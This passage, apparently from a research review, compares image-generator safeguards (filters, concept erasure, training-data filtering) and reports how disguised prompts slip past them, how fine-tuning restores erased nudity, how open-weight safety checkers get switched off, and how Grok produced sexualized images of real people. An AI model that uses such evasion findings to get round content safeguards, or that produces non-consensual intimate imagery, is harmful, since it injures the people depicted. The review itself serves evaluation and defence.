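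They didn't repeat this test on the internal defenses. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap by comparing safeguards on four collections of disguised prompts for nudity. It uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of version 1.4. The table gives the average failure rate for some of the safeguards. DES and SAGE, like AdvUnlearn, retrain the text encoder.

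| Safeguard | Kind | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% |
| Microsoft's filter | Filter | 40.2% |
| OpenAI's filter | Filter | 30.3% |
| Latent Guard | Filter | 27.9% |
| GuardT2I | Filter | 5.9% |
| UCE | Change to the weights | 23.6% |
| ESD | Change to the weights | 15.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | Change to the weights | 1.4% |
| SAGE | Change to the weights | 0.9% |
| DES | Change to the weights | 0.5% |

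The best erasure methods did better here than the best filter, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Yousaf and colleagues scored filters on whether they recognized the prompts, but scored erasure methods on whether a detector found nudity in the pictures. A prompt that a filter misses presumably counts as a failure even if the generator would have produced nothing explicit. The undefended generator produced nothing explicit for 22% of these prompts. The comparison also seems to leave out filters that check the finished picture, which have the best chance of catching a disguised request.

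Farashah and colleagues reported similarly strong erasure results for TEA in 2026. On three collections of disguised prompts, TEA cut the share that produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 92.6% to 1.1%, while ESD cut it to 32.6% and UCE to 43.4%. On the ordinary user prompts in I2P, a detector found over 99% fewer exposed body parts in pictures made with TEA than in the original model's.

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a generator. An image classifier scores the generator's pictures for nudity, and training rewards those that are both safe and faithful to a cleaned-up caption. In effect, this trains a filter's judgments into the generator, probably including some of the filter's mistakes.

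ForceForget reduced the number of exposed body parts in pictures generated from I2P prompts from 810 to 38, and 28 of those 38 were feet, bellies or armpits. On three collections of disguised prompts, 99.6% to 100% of its pictures were safe. It did less well on other harms. When the model was trained against nudity and violence together, 9.5% to 14.3% of the pictures in each of I2P's seven categories were still inappropriate, down from about a third.

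Han and Li also gave each edited generator a nude picture as its starting point and asked for a naked person. Five earlier erasure methods, including ESD, MACE and UCE's successor RECE, produced safe pictures only 8% to 29% of the time, while ForceForget did so 96% of the time. Some of the older methods had performed well on text prompts, so a good score on text is weak evidence of how a method will perform when users can upload pictures. An output filter should have less trouble with this, since it checks only the finished picture, but Han and Li didn't test one.

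### The cost to ordinary pictures

Zhang and colleagues found that internal defenses that gave stronger protection generally produced lower-quality pictures. MACE, the strongest method in most categories, had an FID (lower is better) of 36.52 after it was used to remove sexual, violent and similar content, while TRCE had an FID of 12.11. UCE's FID rose to 50.17 when the researchers used it to remove copyrighted characters. Chen and colleagues also found that MACE damaged pictures more than any other method they tested.

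The newer methods do less damage, but they haven't eliminated the trade-off. ForceForget worsened Stable Diffusion 1.4's FID from 19.59 to 26.73. When Farashah and colleagues doubled the weight of TEA's penalty for changing the encodings of safe prompts, the CLIP score improved from 30.65 to 30.97, but the success rate of disguised prompts rose from 1.1% to 5.0%.

FID and CLIP scores may also miss much of the damage. FID doesn't use the prompt, and CLIP is poor at counting objects or checking which object has which color. Yousaf and colleagues therefore used TIFA, a test with 4,081 ordinary prompts and more than 25,000 questions about the resulting pictures, such as how many objects there are and what color they are. A multimodal model answers the questions, and the score is the percentage of answers that match the prompt.

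| Generator | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score | TIFA score | Disguised and unsafe prompts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 18.1% |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 7.4% |
| SAGE | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 1.2% |

Removing nudity with DES improved the generator's FID score but lowered its TIFA score by 6%. On prompts about food, which are unrelated to nudity, the TIFA score dropped from 84.1 to 71.1. On GenEval, a similar test, MACE lowered the generator's average score by 40%. The original generator drew two requested objects together correctly 35% of the time, compared with 9% after MACE was applied.

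Yousaf and colleagues think that these errors arise because retraining the text encoder pushes the embeddings of different prompts closer together. They measure the spread of the embeddings as

S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

where zᵢ is the embedding of one of B harmless prompts and z̄ is the average of all of them. If "two dogs" and "three dogs" end up with nearly the same embedding, the image network has little to tell it how many dogs to draw. The spread after DES was 80% of the original value, and after AdvUnlearn, which did worse on TIFA, it was 72%. For DES, the kinds of prompt whose embeddings shrank most also tended to lose the most accuracy.

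That pattern alone doesn't prove that shrinkage causes the errors, but an experiment supports the explanation. Adding a penalty to DES for reducing the spread raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5 but hardly changed the success rate of disguised and unsafe prompts. SAGE combines this penalty with another that keeps similar prompts similar. Its results suggest that many of the older methods' side effects were avoidable, at least on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

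A filter that only blocks doesn't change the pictures it allows, so it harms only the users whose requests it wrongly refuses. Erasure introduces small errors for all users, who may not notice them.

### Do the results apply to newer generators?

Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and newer generators are generally riskier. Zhang and colleagues ran their prompts through eight open models with no added defenses:

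| Generator | Average over 14 categories | Explicit pornography | Drug crimes | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-alpha | 0.774 | 0.208 | 0.829 | 0.529 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.790 | 0.976 | 0.741 | 0.737 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.820 | 0.707 | 0.807 | 0.822 |
| CogView4 | 0.881 | 0.760 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| Janus Pro | 0.888 | 0.974 | 0.968 | 0.905 |
| FLUX | 0.889 | 0.955 | 0.911 | 0.965 |
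| HiDream | 0.903 | 0.781 | 0.994 | 0.968 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.923 | 0.834 | 0.987 | 0.982 |

The researchers suggest that better generators follow instructions more closely, including harmful ones, and can draw things that older models couldn't, such as legible logos. The selection of prompts biases the results against Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, but it can't easily explain the high scores of CogView4, Janus Pro and HiDream. Explicit pornography is an exception to the trend, with several newer models scoring lower on it than Stable Diffusion 1.4. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of these models have built-in limits like PixArt-alpha's.

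Zhang and colleagues tested the defenses and filters only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so applying their results to the other seven models is partly guesswork. The results for prompt filters should carry over best, because a keyword list blocks the same prompts whichever generator it is used with. If the list let through 15% of the harmful prompts for Stable Diffusion 3, as it did for version 1.4, the average risk ratio would be about 0.14 instead of 0.12.

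Erasure has so far carried over less well to other models. TEA reduced the success rate of disguised prompts by 99% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but by 82% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 42.8% to 7.5%. On FLUX.1-dev, using the encoders trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5, it reduced the rate by 63%, from 66.2% to 24.5%. SAGE let through 1.2% of disguised and unsafe prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 12.2% on version 2.1, which was still much better than AlignGuard's 36.5%.

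The FLUX results look worse than they are, because the nudity detector made many mistakes. Farashah and colleagues looked at pictures it had flagged and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. With a model that checks the whole picture against a safety policy, the average success rate was about 26% before TEA and 6% after it. The results differed most on one collection of prompts, where the detector flagged 68% of the original FLUX pictures and the policy-based model only 12%. An output filter that made the same mistakes as the detector would block pictures of people in summer clothes.

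## What survives when the weights are public

All the filter results so far assume that the filter is running. A hosted service can ensure that it is, but with open weights the user decides whether to run it. Turning the filters off removes all the protection they provide, whereas the effect of erasure is in the weights that people download.

Trained-in safety keeps this advantage over external filters in open models only while nobody trains the model further, and people often do. How much protection lasts depends on whether a user runs the model as downloaded, customizes it for an unrelated purpose, or tries to restore what the developer removed.

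### The filter that came with Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with open weights, a license and the safety checker described earlier. The generator produces the same image whether or not the checker runs.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the checker as trivial to disable for anyone who had downloaded the system, and concludes that none of the precautions around the release was a substantial barrier to misuse. Stability AI had no practical way to enforce its terms of use, and it didn't report testing whether the model could make intimate pictures of real people.

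OpenAI had released DALL·E 2 four months earlier, but kept it on its own computers, filtered its training data, and checked both prompts and pictures. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of it. People used Stable Diffusion at scale to make intimate images of particular people, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone did the same with DALL·E 2. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the filters on, because Stability AI had also trained its model on barely filtered data.

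Hosting a model doesn't help much if the provider's controls are weak. xAI runs its chatbot, Grok, on the company's computers, yet at its peak in January 2026 Grok produced 7,751 sexualized images an hour.

A filter that users can remove is still useful. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such tools can be very valuable to release alongside open models, even though users can easily disable them. A company that builds a website around Stable Diffusion can leave its safety checker on, and visitors to the site can't remove it. The checker also helps people at home who don't want to see explicit pictures by accident, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights and wants those pictures.

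### Running the model as downloaded

Zheng and colleagues designed OPSD-Erase for this case, in which a private user removes the filters but doesn't change the weights. The erasure results in the previous section apply directly here, because the researchers tested the edited generators without filters. The best methods stopped nearly all disguised prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but did less well on newer generators.

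A low rate per prompt protects less here than on a hosted service, though, because nobody counts a private user's failed attempts and there is no account to suspend. Someone with the weights can also search systematically for inputs that bring an erased concept back, as Lu and colleagues did.

### Losing the safeguard by accident

Many people download an open generator to customize it, perhaps to draw their own dog or imitate a house style. They do this by fine-tuning it on their own pictures.

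In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning brings erased concepts back. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the edited models on images from the same broad area but without the erased concept. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. They chose the images at random, without trying to undo the erasure.

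The table shows how often automatic classifiers detected the erased content before and after this training, for six of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Erasure method | Celebrities | Everyday objects | Violence, hate, harassment and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
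| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Further training undid nearly all of the effect of ESD, EraseDiff and SHS. UCE barely changed, but it had done little to block unsafe content. Its rate of inappropriate pictures was 65% before further training, on prompts chosen for having at least a 70% chance of producing one. MACE is the most encouraging for safety, since its rate of unsafe content started much lower and rose by only about four points.

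Sometimes the erased content came back without anyone asking for it. When prompted for an airplane, one fine-tuned model drew a car, which was supposed to have been erased. Four of the seven methods had this problem in at least one test.

To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyzed a simplified, linear diffusion model. Erasure and later training each move the weights in certain directions. The researchers proved that any overlap between the two sets of directions brings back some of the erased concept. Even a small overlap can have a large effect where the training loss is nearly flat, because a weak push moves the weights a long way there. Real generators aren't linear, so the proof offers a plausible explanation but doesn't predict how much of a concept will return.

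#### Four photographs of a dog

In November 2026, *Erased but Recoverable* reported a similar test for nudity, using customization less related to the erased concept. The researchers erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then trained each edited model to draw a specific dog, using four photographs of it. The table shows the share of prompts that produced nudity before and after that training.

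| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | Disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% → 50% | 76% → 91% |
| UCE | 28% → 54% | 86% → 89% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% → 30% | 12% → 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% → 14% | 38% → 38% |
| SHACE | 2% → 6% | 14% → 26% |

Co-Erasing looked as effective as any other method at release, but fine-tuning the model on four pictures of a dog was enough to undo the erasure. A developer who tested the model only before release would have had no warning. The dog's owner probably wouldn't notice either, because the customized model would draw the dog well.

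The absolute rates are probably too high, since the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, but that matters less when comparing rates before and after. UCE's sharp decline here is harder to explain, because it was so stable in the earlier study. The two studies used different concepts, detectors and training methods, and any of these could be responsible. The concept certainly matters, since training on the same dog hardly affected UCE when the researchers had erased Van Gogh's style instead of nudity.

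ResAlign and SHACE hold up better because their designers planned for later training. ResAlign simulates fine-tuning while it erases. SHACE, which *Erased but Recoverable* introduces, chooses where in the network to put the edit. It looks at the attention heads, small units that work in parallel inside each attention layer, and measures how much ordinary customization changes each one. Part of the measure is

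similarity = ‖U₀ᵀU‖² / r

where U₀ and U hold the r main directions of the head's output before and after customization. The similarity is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they are all at right angles. SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads untouched and makes its changes elsewhere. The idea is that customization tends to return stable heads to their original behavior, so an edit stored there wouldn't last.

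The paper's experiments support only part of this explanation. When guns were the erased concept and no heads were protected, learning the dog raised the rate from 0% to 34%. Protecting the 30 most stable heads kept it to 6%, but protecting 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones kept it to 4%. Protecting some heads therefore seems to matter more than which heads are protected. Choosing the stable heads did help against disguised prompts, where the rate after customization was 16%, compared with about 40% for the other choices.

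On the whole, accidental loss looks like a problem that developers can reduce a lot, provided they test for it.

### Putting the concept back on purpose

Removal is less durable when someone trains the model on what the developer removed. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested this with harmless objects erased by two methods, ESD and UCE. After a little further training, the models could generate the objects again with high visual fidelity. The paper concludes that these methods often leave the underlying ability intact.

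Resistance to clever prompts doesn't protect a model against malicious fine-tuning. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) found that such fine-tuning could restore erased concepts even in models that developers had hardened against disguised prompts. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reversed several leading erasure methods that rely on fine-tuning, then proposed one that is harder to reverse but not guaranteed to be irreversible.

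Kamachee and colleagues have made similar progress with a method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on explicit pictures while still letting the model learn harmless ones. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, so 2,500 steps is a real obstacle, but someone can always keep training. *Erased but Recoverable* concedes that SHACE, like other methods that edit the weights, offers no general guarantee against deliberate relearning. Casper and colleagues go further, saying that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard and that developers can only hope to make the work laborious enough.

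According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children.

### Filtering children out of the training data

Filtering a concept out of the training data might last longer than erasing it from a trained generator, because a generator that never learned the concept has nothing to revive. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a version of filtering that child-safety organizations recommend. Removing known abuse images is not enough, because generators can combine what they learned from separate pictures, so the developer also has to remove images of either children or sexual content. The researchers chose to remove children, partly because "a person under 18" is much easier to define than "sexually explicit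 conduct."

They began by defining success. A developer can call a model secure against a particular kind of misuse if

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time someone needs to modify the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts needed for a good chance of success. The developer chooses t_max, which might be 20 years. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it takes 299 attempts to reach a 95% chance of at least one success.

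The inequality shows why open and closed models need different protection. Users of a closed model usually can't modify it, so t₁ is zero and the developer has to make Q very large. With open weights, a user can spend time t₁ modifying the model to lower Q, so the developer needs t₁ to be very large too, ideally close to the effort of training a new generator from scratch.

The filtering was hard to do well. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic ways to find pictures of children. The best one found 94% of those pictures, but would still miss millions in a collection of billions. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

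The researchers then trained small generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two picture collections. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge whether the pictures showed one. Filtering made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce, and further training removed nearly all of that difficulty. They conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

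Better detectors wouldn't make filtering the training data sufficient when the weights are public. To imitate a perfect filter, the team tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After further training on pictures of it, the model could draw the character and place it in new scenes.

Filtering also harmed legitimate uses. One filtered generator was worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures contained children and were removed from its training data. The filtered models drew older women for the prompt "mother," and one tended to turn both "mother" and "woman" into paintings or other stylized images. A detector with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and caused others. Even a perfect filter would hinder anyone who needs a picture of a school classroom.

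The study doesn't settle what filtering can achieve in general. It didn't test the approach used for DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers removed sexual images from the training data but kept images of children. A child in glasses may also be easier or harder for a generator to put together than the images the researchers worry about. The result of the Pokémon experiment should apply more widely, since it doesn't depend on which concept is missing.

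### What people actually use

Kamachee and colleagues looked at which open models people use to make explicit material. They argue that developers' choices about data and safeguards predictably shape the abuse that follows.

Their best evidence is the history of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained version 1 on data that included a lot of explicit material, then filtered such material out for version 2. On Civitai, searches for explicit images returned at least 179,345 results for version 1 and its offshoots, but only 128 for version 2. Users complained online that version 2 was no good for nudity, and some said people had abandoned it for that reason.

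Civitai had 37,075 explicit customized models based on version 1 and 186 based on version 2, a ratio of about 200 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the effect of filtering, because version 2 was unpopular for harmless uses too. The published proportions imply that version 1 also had about 80 times as many harmless models, so relative to its harmless models, it had about two and a half times as many explicit ones. That figure may understate the effect, since the filtering was probably one reason people avoided version 2. Users also complained that version 2 was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles.

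The evidence on video generators is messier. The researchers counted search results for ten open models in ordinary and explicit Reddit communities and checked what safeguards each developer reported. The table shows five of the ten.

| Video model | Technical safeguards reported | Share of ordinary results | Share of explicit results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | None | 24.0% | 45.5% |
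| Wan 2.x | Brief mention of data filtering | 15.8% | 40.1% |
| LTX-Video | None | 10.9% | 0.5% |
| Cosmos | Data filtering and later training | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| Mochi 1 | Brief mention of data filtering | 4.4% | 0.2% |

Stable Video Diffusion and Cosmos fit the argument well. Wan 2.x doesn't seem to, because its developer, Alibaba, says it filtered all the training data for explicit content. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the filtering was weak, but Alibaba gave too little detail to check this and didn't answer their questions. LTX-Video had no reported safeguards and hardly appeared in the explicit communities, although it appeared more often on Civitai.

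"Predictably" is therefore a strong word for these results. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't directly link safeguards to harm because developers report so little. They also had to use explicit content in general as a stand-in for intimate images made without consent.

### How both can be right

Creţu and colleagues ask whether a determined person can get a forbidden picture out of a model, while Kamachee and colleagues ask how many such pictures people make. A safeguard that fails to stop a determined person can still greatly reduce that number.

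Suppose that 1,000 people would make an intimate picture of someone they know if it took one click (the numbers are invented). If they had to look for a specially modified model, 100 of them would bother. If they had to modify one themselves, ten would. A safeguard that forces everyone to do their own training would therefore stop 990 of the 1,000, but not the remaining ten.

Some evidence from digital piracy suggests that small obstacles work. Kamachee and colleagues cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though anyone could still find the material with some effort. They also note that many people who make intimate deepfakes are minors. Small obstacles may well deter teenagers who are acting on impulse.

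The argument is much weaker for sexual images of children. Creţu and colleagues point out that the people who want these images are already breaking the law, are patient, and are likely to work together to make safeguards easier to remove. A safeguard that takes an evening to undo may make almost no difference to them.

Sharing is a problem for the friction argument in every case. If one of the ten people uploads a modified model, the other 990 no longer have to train anything. Kamachee and colleagues themselves say that modified versions, more than the original models, are a major source of misuse. Friction then depends on whether websites host those versions. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users archived more than 5,000 of them and reuploaded them to Hugging Face.

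People can also switch to another model. Those who gave up on Stable Diffusion 2 could go back to version 1, which was still available, so the Civitai figures show that filtering reduced misuse of one model, but not that it reduced misuse overall. Kamachee and colleagues reply that this doesn't justify releasing another unprotected model, and that early choices shape what later developers and users expect. That seems right, but a safeguard in a new model probably does the most good when the model is clearly better than the unprotected alternatives, because switching then means using a worse model.

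### What Black Forest Labs did with FLUX.2

Black Forest Labs, the German-American company behind the FLUX generators, is a useful test case because it releases strong models with open weights and has described its safeguards in some detail. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) covers FLUX.2, a family with five open models.

The company first filtered several categories of nude and pornographic pictures out of the training data. It also worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known images of child abuse. It then fine-tuned the models several times to suppress intimate images of real people and sexual images of children, for both written prompts and uploaded pictures.

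Cinder, an outside firm, tested the models at several stages of development with about 3,800 prompts, and people labeled the results. The later fine-tuning reduced the number of successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions. The released models also had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

These are good results for people who run the models as downloaded. But the company reported them itself, and its chart gives failure rates only relative to the worst model tested, so the absolute rates are unknown. The earlier versions were presumably already trained on the filtered data. If so, filtering alone left most of the problem in place, and most of the protection comes from fine-tuning, the kind of change that later training often reverses in Stable Diffusion.

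Black Forest Labs says its tests couldn't directly measure resistance to harmful fine-tuning. It expects its safeguards to be harder to circumvent than those of other models, but published no experiment to support this. None of the ten video developers in the study by Kamachee and colleagues reported testing a model after such fine-tuning either.

The table shows which of the FLUX.2 measures still do something once a copy is on someone else's computer.

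| Measure | Effect on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Remains, but deliberate training can supply what is missing |
| Safety fine-tuning | Remains in an unmodified copy; untested after customization |
| Filters supplied with the open models | Work only if the user or deployer runs them |
| Filters on the company's hosted service | None |
| Testing before release | None directly, though it shaped the weights that people download |
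| Monitoring and takedown requests | Can reach public websites and shared models, but not private copies |

The license for the most capable open models also legally requires users to run filters, but no technical measure enforces this. Similarly, the company's claim that standard moderation can remove nearly all the remaining failures is true of deployers who moderate, but has little bearing on anyone else.

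FLUX 3 reached the European market on July 16, 2026. In its *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, Black Forest Labs says it filtered the new model's training images, video and audio for safety and removed illegal or harmful content. Unlike the account of FLUX.2, the summary doesn't list nudity as a category of filtered content. The company also trained FLUX 3 partly on pictures made by its earlier models, and used some of this synthetic data for safety research.

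The form covers only training data, so it doesn't show whether FLUX 3 had the same safety fine-tuning, filters or outside tests as FLUX.2, or whether its weights are public. These questions are more pressing than they were for FLUX.2 because FLUX 3 also makes video.

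## Changing the rules after release

A hosted service can change its rules at any time, but a developer can't change the rules for copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Hosted services often have to make changes, because laws and public opinion shift and people ask for pictures that nobody foresaw. Supporters of separate filters say changing the rules is much easier when they are outside the generator. An operator can edit a filter's policy without retraining the generator or affecting the pictures that the policy allows.

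For hosted services this is mostly true, but how much work a change takes depends on the rule. A filter detects something in a request or a picture, then applies a rule to it. Changing the rule can take minutes, but building a new detector takes much more work.

### Public figures and living artists

OpenAI tried to block all pictures of public figures in its DALL·E generators. When it launched GPT-4o's image generation in March 2025, it replaced the ban with narrower limits. Users could depict adult public figures, subject to the same safeguards as edits to uploaded photographs of people, including those against violence, hateful imagery and erotic content. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, and it let public figures opt out of being depicted.

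OpenAI was more cautious about artists. The new generator could imitate some artists when a prompt named them, so OpenAI added a refusal for requests for images in the style of a living artist. It described this as a conservative choice while it learned how artists were using the system. The generator kept the ability to imitate them, so OpenAI could relax the rule later without retraining it.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, gave the reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). The company was moving from blanket refusals toward a more precise approach focused on real-world harm. It offered the opt-out because it didn't want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection. Jang also argued that developers tend to overlook the jokes and ideas that broad bans prevent. She partly credited the more permissive policies to "more precise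 technical levers," meaning better detection that let OpenAI replace a crude rule with a finer one.

A filter works well for an opt-out list because the operator can add or delete one name at a time. Researchers have erased 100 celebrities from a generator at once, so a developer could probably enforce the list by editing the model's weights instead. But each new name would require another edit, and the developer would have to reverse that edit if the person changed their mind.

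However, OpenAI replaced the generator at the same time as it changed the rule in 2025, so the change isn't a clean test of how easily filters adapt. The new rule also fell far short of allowing everything. The Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show 15 well-known people at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reported that ChatGPT's 4o generator allowed about half of them, while Grok allowed anything and Sora, OpenAI's video app, was highly restricted. OpenAI was therefore applying quite different rules in two of its products.

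### One generator, several sets of rules

External filters can apply different rules to different users of the same generator. OpenAI uses them to apply stricter rules to users it believes are under 18, with extra protections against pictures that promote self-harm or extremism. A developer who relied only on training would have to make a separate version for teenagers or give adults the teenagers' version.

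Business customers may also get some control. OpenAI's programming interface has a "low" moderation setting, and Black Forest Labs gave FLUX1.1-Pro an adjustable safety scale. These settings change how strict a service is, but they don't let customers write their own rules. The publisher of the nursing textbook wants to allow more anatomy without allowing more pornography, which may not be possible with a single scale. The provider also decides how far the scale goes, and loosening one filter doesn't necessarily loosen the others.

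Detectors can also serve more than one product. OpenAI built its classifier for uploaded photographs of children from one it already used for Sora. It planned to consider allowing some edits to such photographs. If it later allowed them, it could keep the classifier and the generator and change only what happens when the classifier finds a child.

### Adding a rule about religious dress

A company may discover a harm that its policy doesn't mention. In October 2026, after a French politician posted an altered picture of a real Muslim woman without her hijab, the *Guardian* used AI-generated portraits to test how AI assistants edit clothing. ChatGPT and Grok both removed a hijab on request but refused to remove a dress, according to bdnews24.com's *AI disrobing hijabs* (2026). Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab, then removed it when the request was reworded.

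ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing a dress would expose the person's body, whereas removing a hijab changes a head covering. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that Grok refused to remove the dress but offered to change it to underwear. A chatbot's account of its own behavior is poor evidence of how its developer wrote the rules. Still, the results fit a policy that defines harm as nudity and leaves out the privacy and religious practice of the person in the picture.

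A rule about hijabs alone would be too narrow, because ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). A better version might be: "Do not remove religious dress from a person in an uploaded photograph without that person's consent." The table lists what the company would have to do to add this rule in each of four ways.

| Method | Steps |
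|---|---|
| Edit a written filter policy | Write the rule and its exceptions; collect test cases; check that the filter follows the new rule and still follows the old ones; switch it on |
| Retrain a classifier | Collect pictures from before and after editing; label each pair; train the classifier; set a threshold; test it; switch it on |
| Fine-tune the generator | Collect photographs, requests and acceptable results; add examples of edits that should still work; train the generator; retest its safety and general quality; replace the old version |
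| Erase a concept | Name the concept; choose a replacement and a list of concepts to preserve; edit the weights; retest safety and general quality; replace the old version |

Editing the policy takes the least work, most of it testing. But a filter may not follow the new rule reliably. In the tests by Song and colleagues, even a model trained to apply different policies to the same picture was right only 78% of the time. A filter that checks only the finished picture will also allow an image of a clothed woman with uncovered hair, because nothing in the picture itself is objectionable. It has to compare that picture with the uploaded photograph, or consider the photograph together with the request, as OpenAI's Images 2.5 does.

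Consider three users:

- Anna uploads a photograph of a colleague in a hijab and asks for it to be removed.
- Basma uploads a photograph of herself in a hijab and makes the same request.
- Clara uploads a photograph of a woman with uncovered hair and asks for a new background.

All three could end up with nearly the same picture, but the rule forbids only Anna's. A filter that has the photograph and the request can distinguish Clara from the other two. It can't distinguish Anna from Basma, because nothing in the files shows who consented. The company would have to block both or trust what users claim.

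According to Jang, OpenAI's earlier system refused requests such as making someone heavier, which unintentionally implied that being heavier was offensive. Refusing to edit Basma's own portrait might seem just as patronizing. The company may still decide to refuse in order to protect people in the position of Anna's colleague, but a written rule at least makes that decision easy to reverse.

A retrained classifier or fine-tuned generator runs into the same problem with consent. Either can learn to distinguish Clara's request from the others if the training examples include the original photograph. A fine-tuned generator could also do something more useful than refuse, such as make the other requested changes and leave the hijab alone.

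Concept erasure fits badly because the rule forbids an edit to a person, and that edit isn't a visual concept. ESD's formula, for example, links a concept c to a single finished picture. Here a violation depends on two pictures and a fact about the world:

violation = religious dress in the original + no religious dress in the result + no consent

No choice of c captures this. Erasing "hijab" would make the generator worse at drawing hijabs and could lead it to draw hair instead, which is the harm the company wanted to prevent. Erasing "uncovered hair" would damage pictures of most people. A developer could train an editing model to respond differently when the original photograph shows religious dress, but that would be ordinary fine-tuning rather than erasure.

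#### When nobody asks for the edit

Filters have a weakness here too. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases*, a 2026 letter to the newspaper *Dawn*, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot services, 22 of which replaced the hijab with AI-generated hair.

Filters are good at adding prohibitions, but they can't give a generator an ability it lacks. If a woman uploads a photo and asks only for a professional portrait, and the generator changes her clothes, her request contains nothing for a prompt filter to block. A filter that compared the two pictures could withhold the result, but she still wouldn't have a portrait. The generator has to get better at preserving what people wear, probably through more suitable training pictures.

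### Grok in January 2026

The restrictions that xAI and X placed on Grok show how quickly a company can change its rules under pressure. Grok answers public posts on the social network X through its own account. Between December 25 and January 1, about half of the 20,000 pictures in a sample from that account showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

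In its first official response, on January 3, X blamed users for the illegal pictures and threatened to suspend them but announced no changes to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Over the following week, the company placed its first limit on making and editing images, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia followed the next day.

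X announced broader restrictions on January 14. It had introduced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. It also blocked users from generating such pictures through Grok on X in places where the pictures are illegal. Kapoor (2026) adds in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that xAI had limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers to prevent anonymous abuse.

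Eleven days after X blamed its users, the public account had already improved. In AI Forensics' sample from January 13 and 14, fewer than 10% of the pictures showed people in minimal clothing. The sample came from the day of the announcement and the day before, so the earlier limits or unannounced changes probably caused much of the improvement.

The new rules still left large gaps. AI Forensics found that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit pictures than the account on X, including full nudity. A reporter at The Verge found that Grok would still undress men, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website did this without requiring an account.

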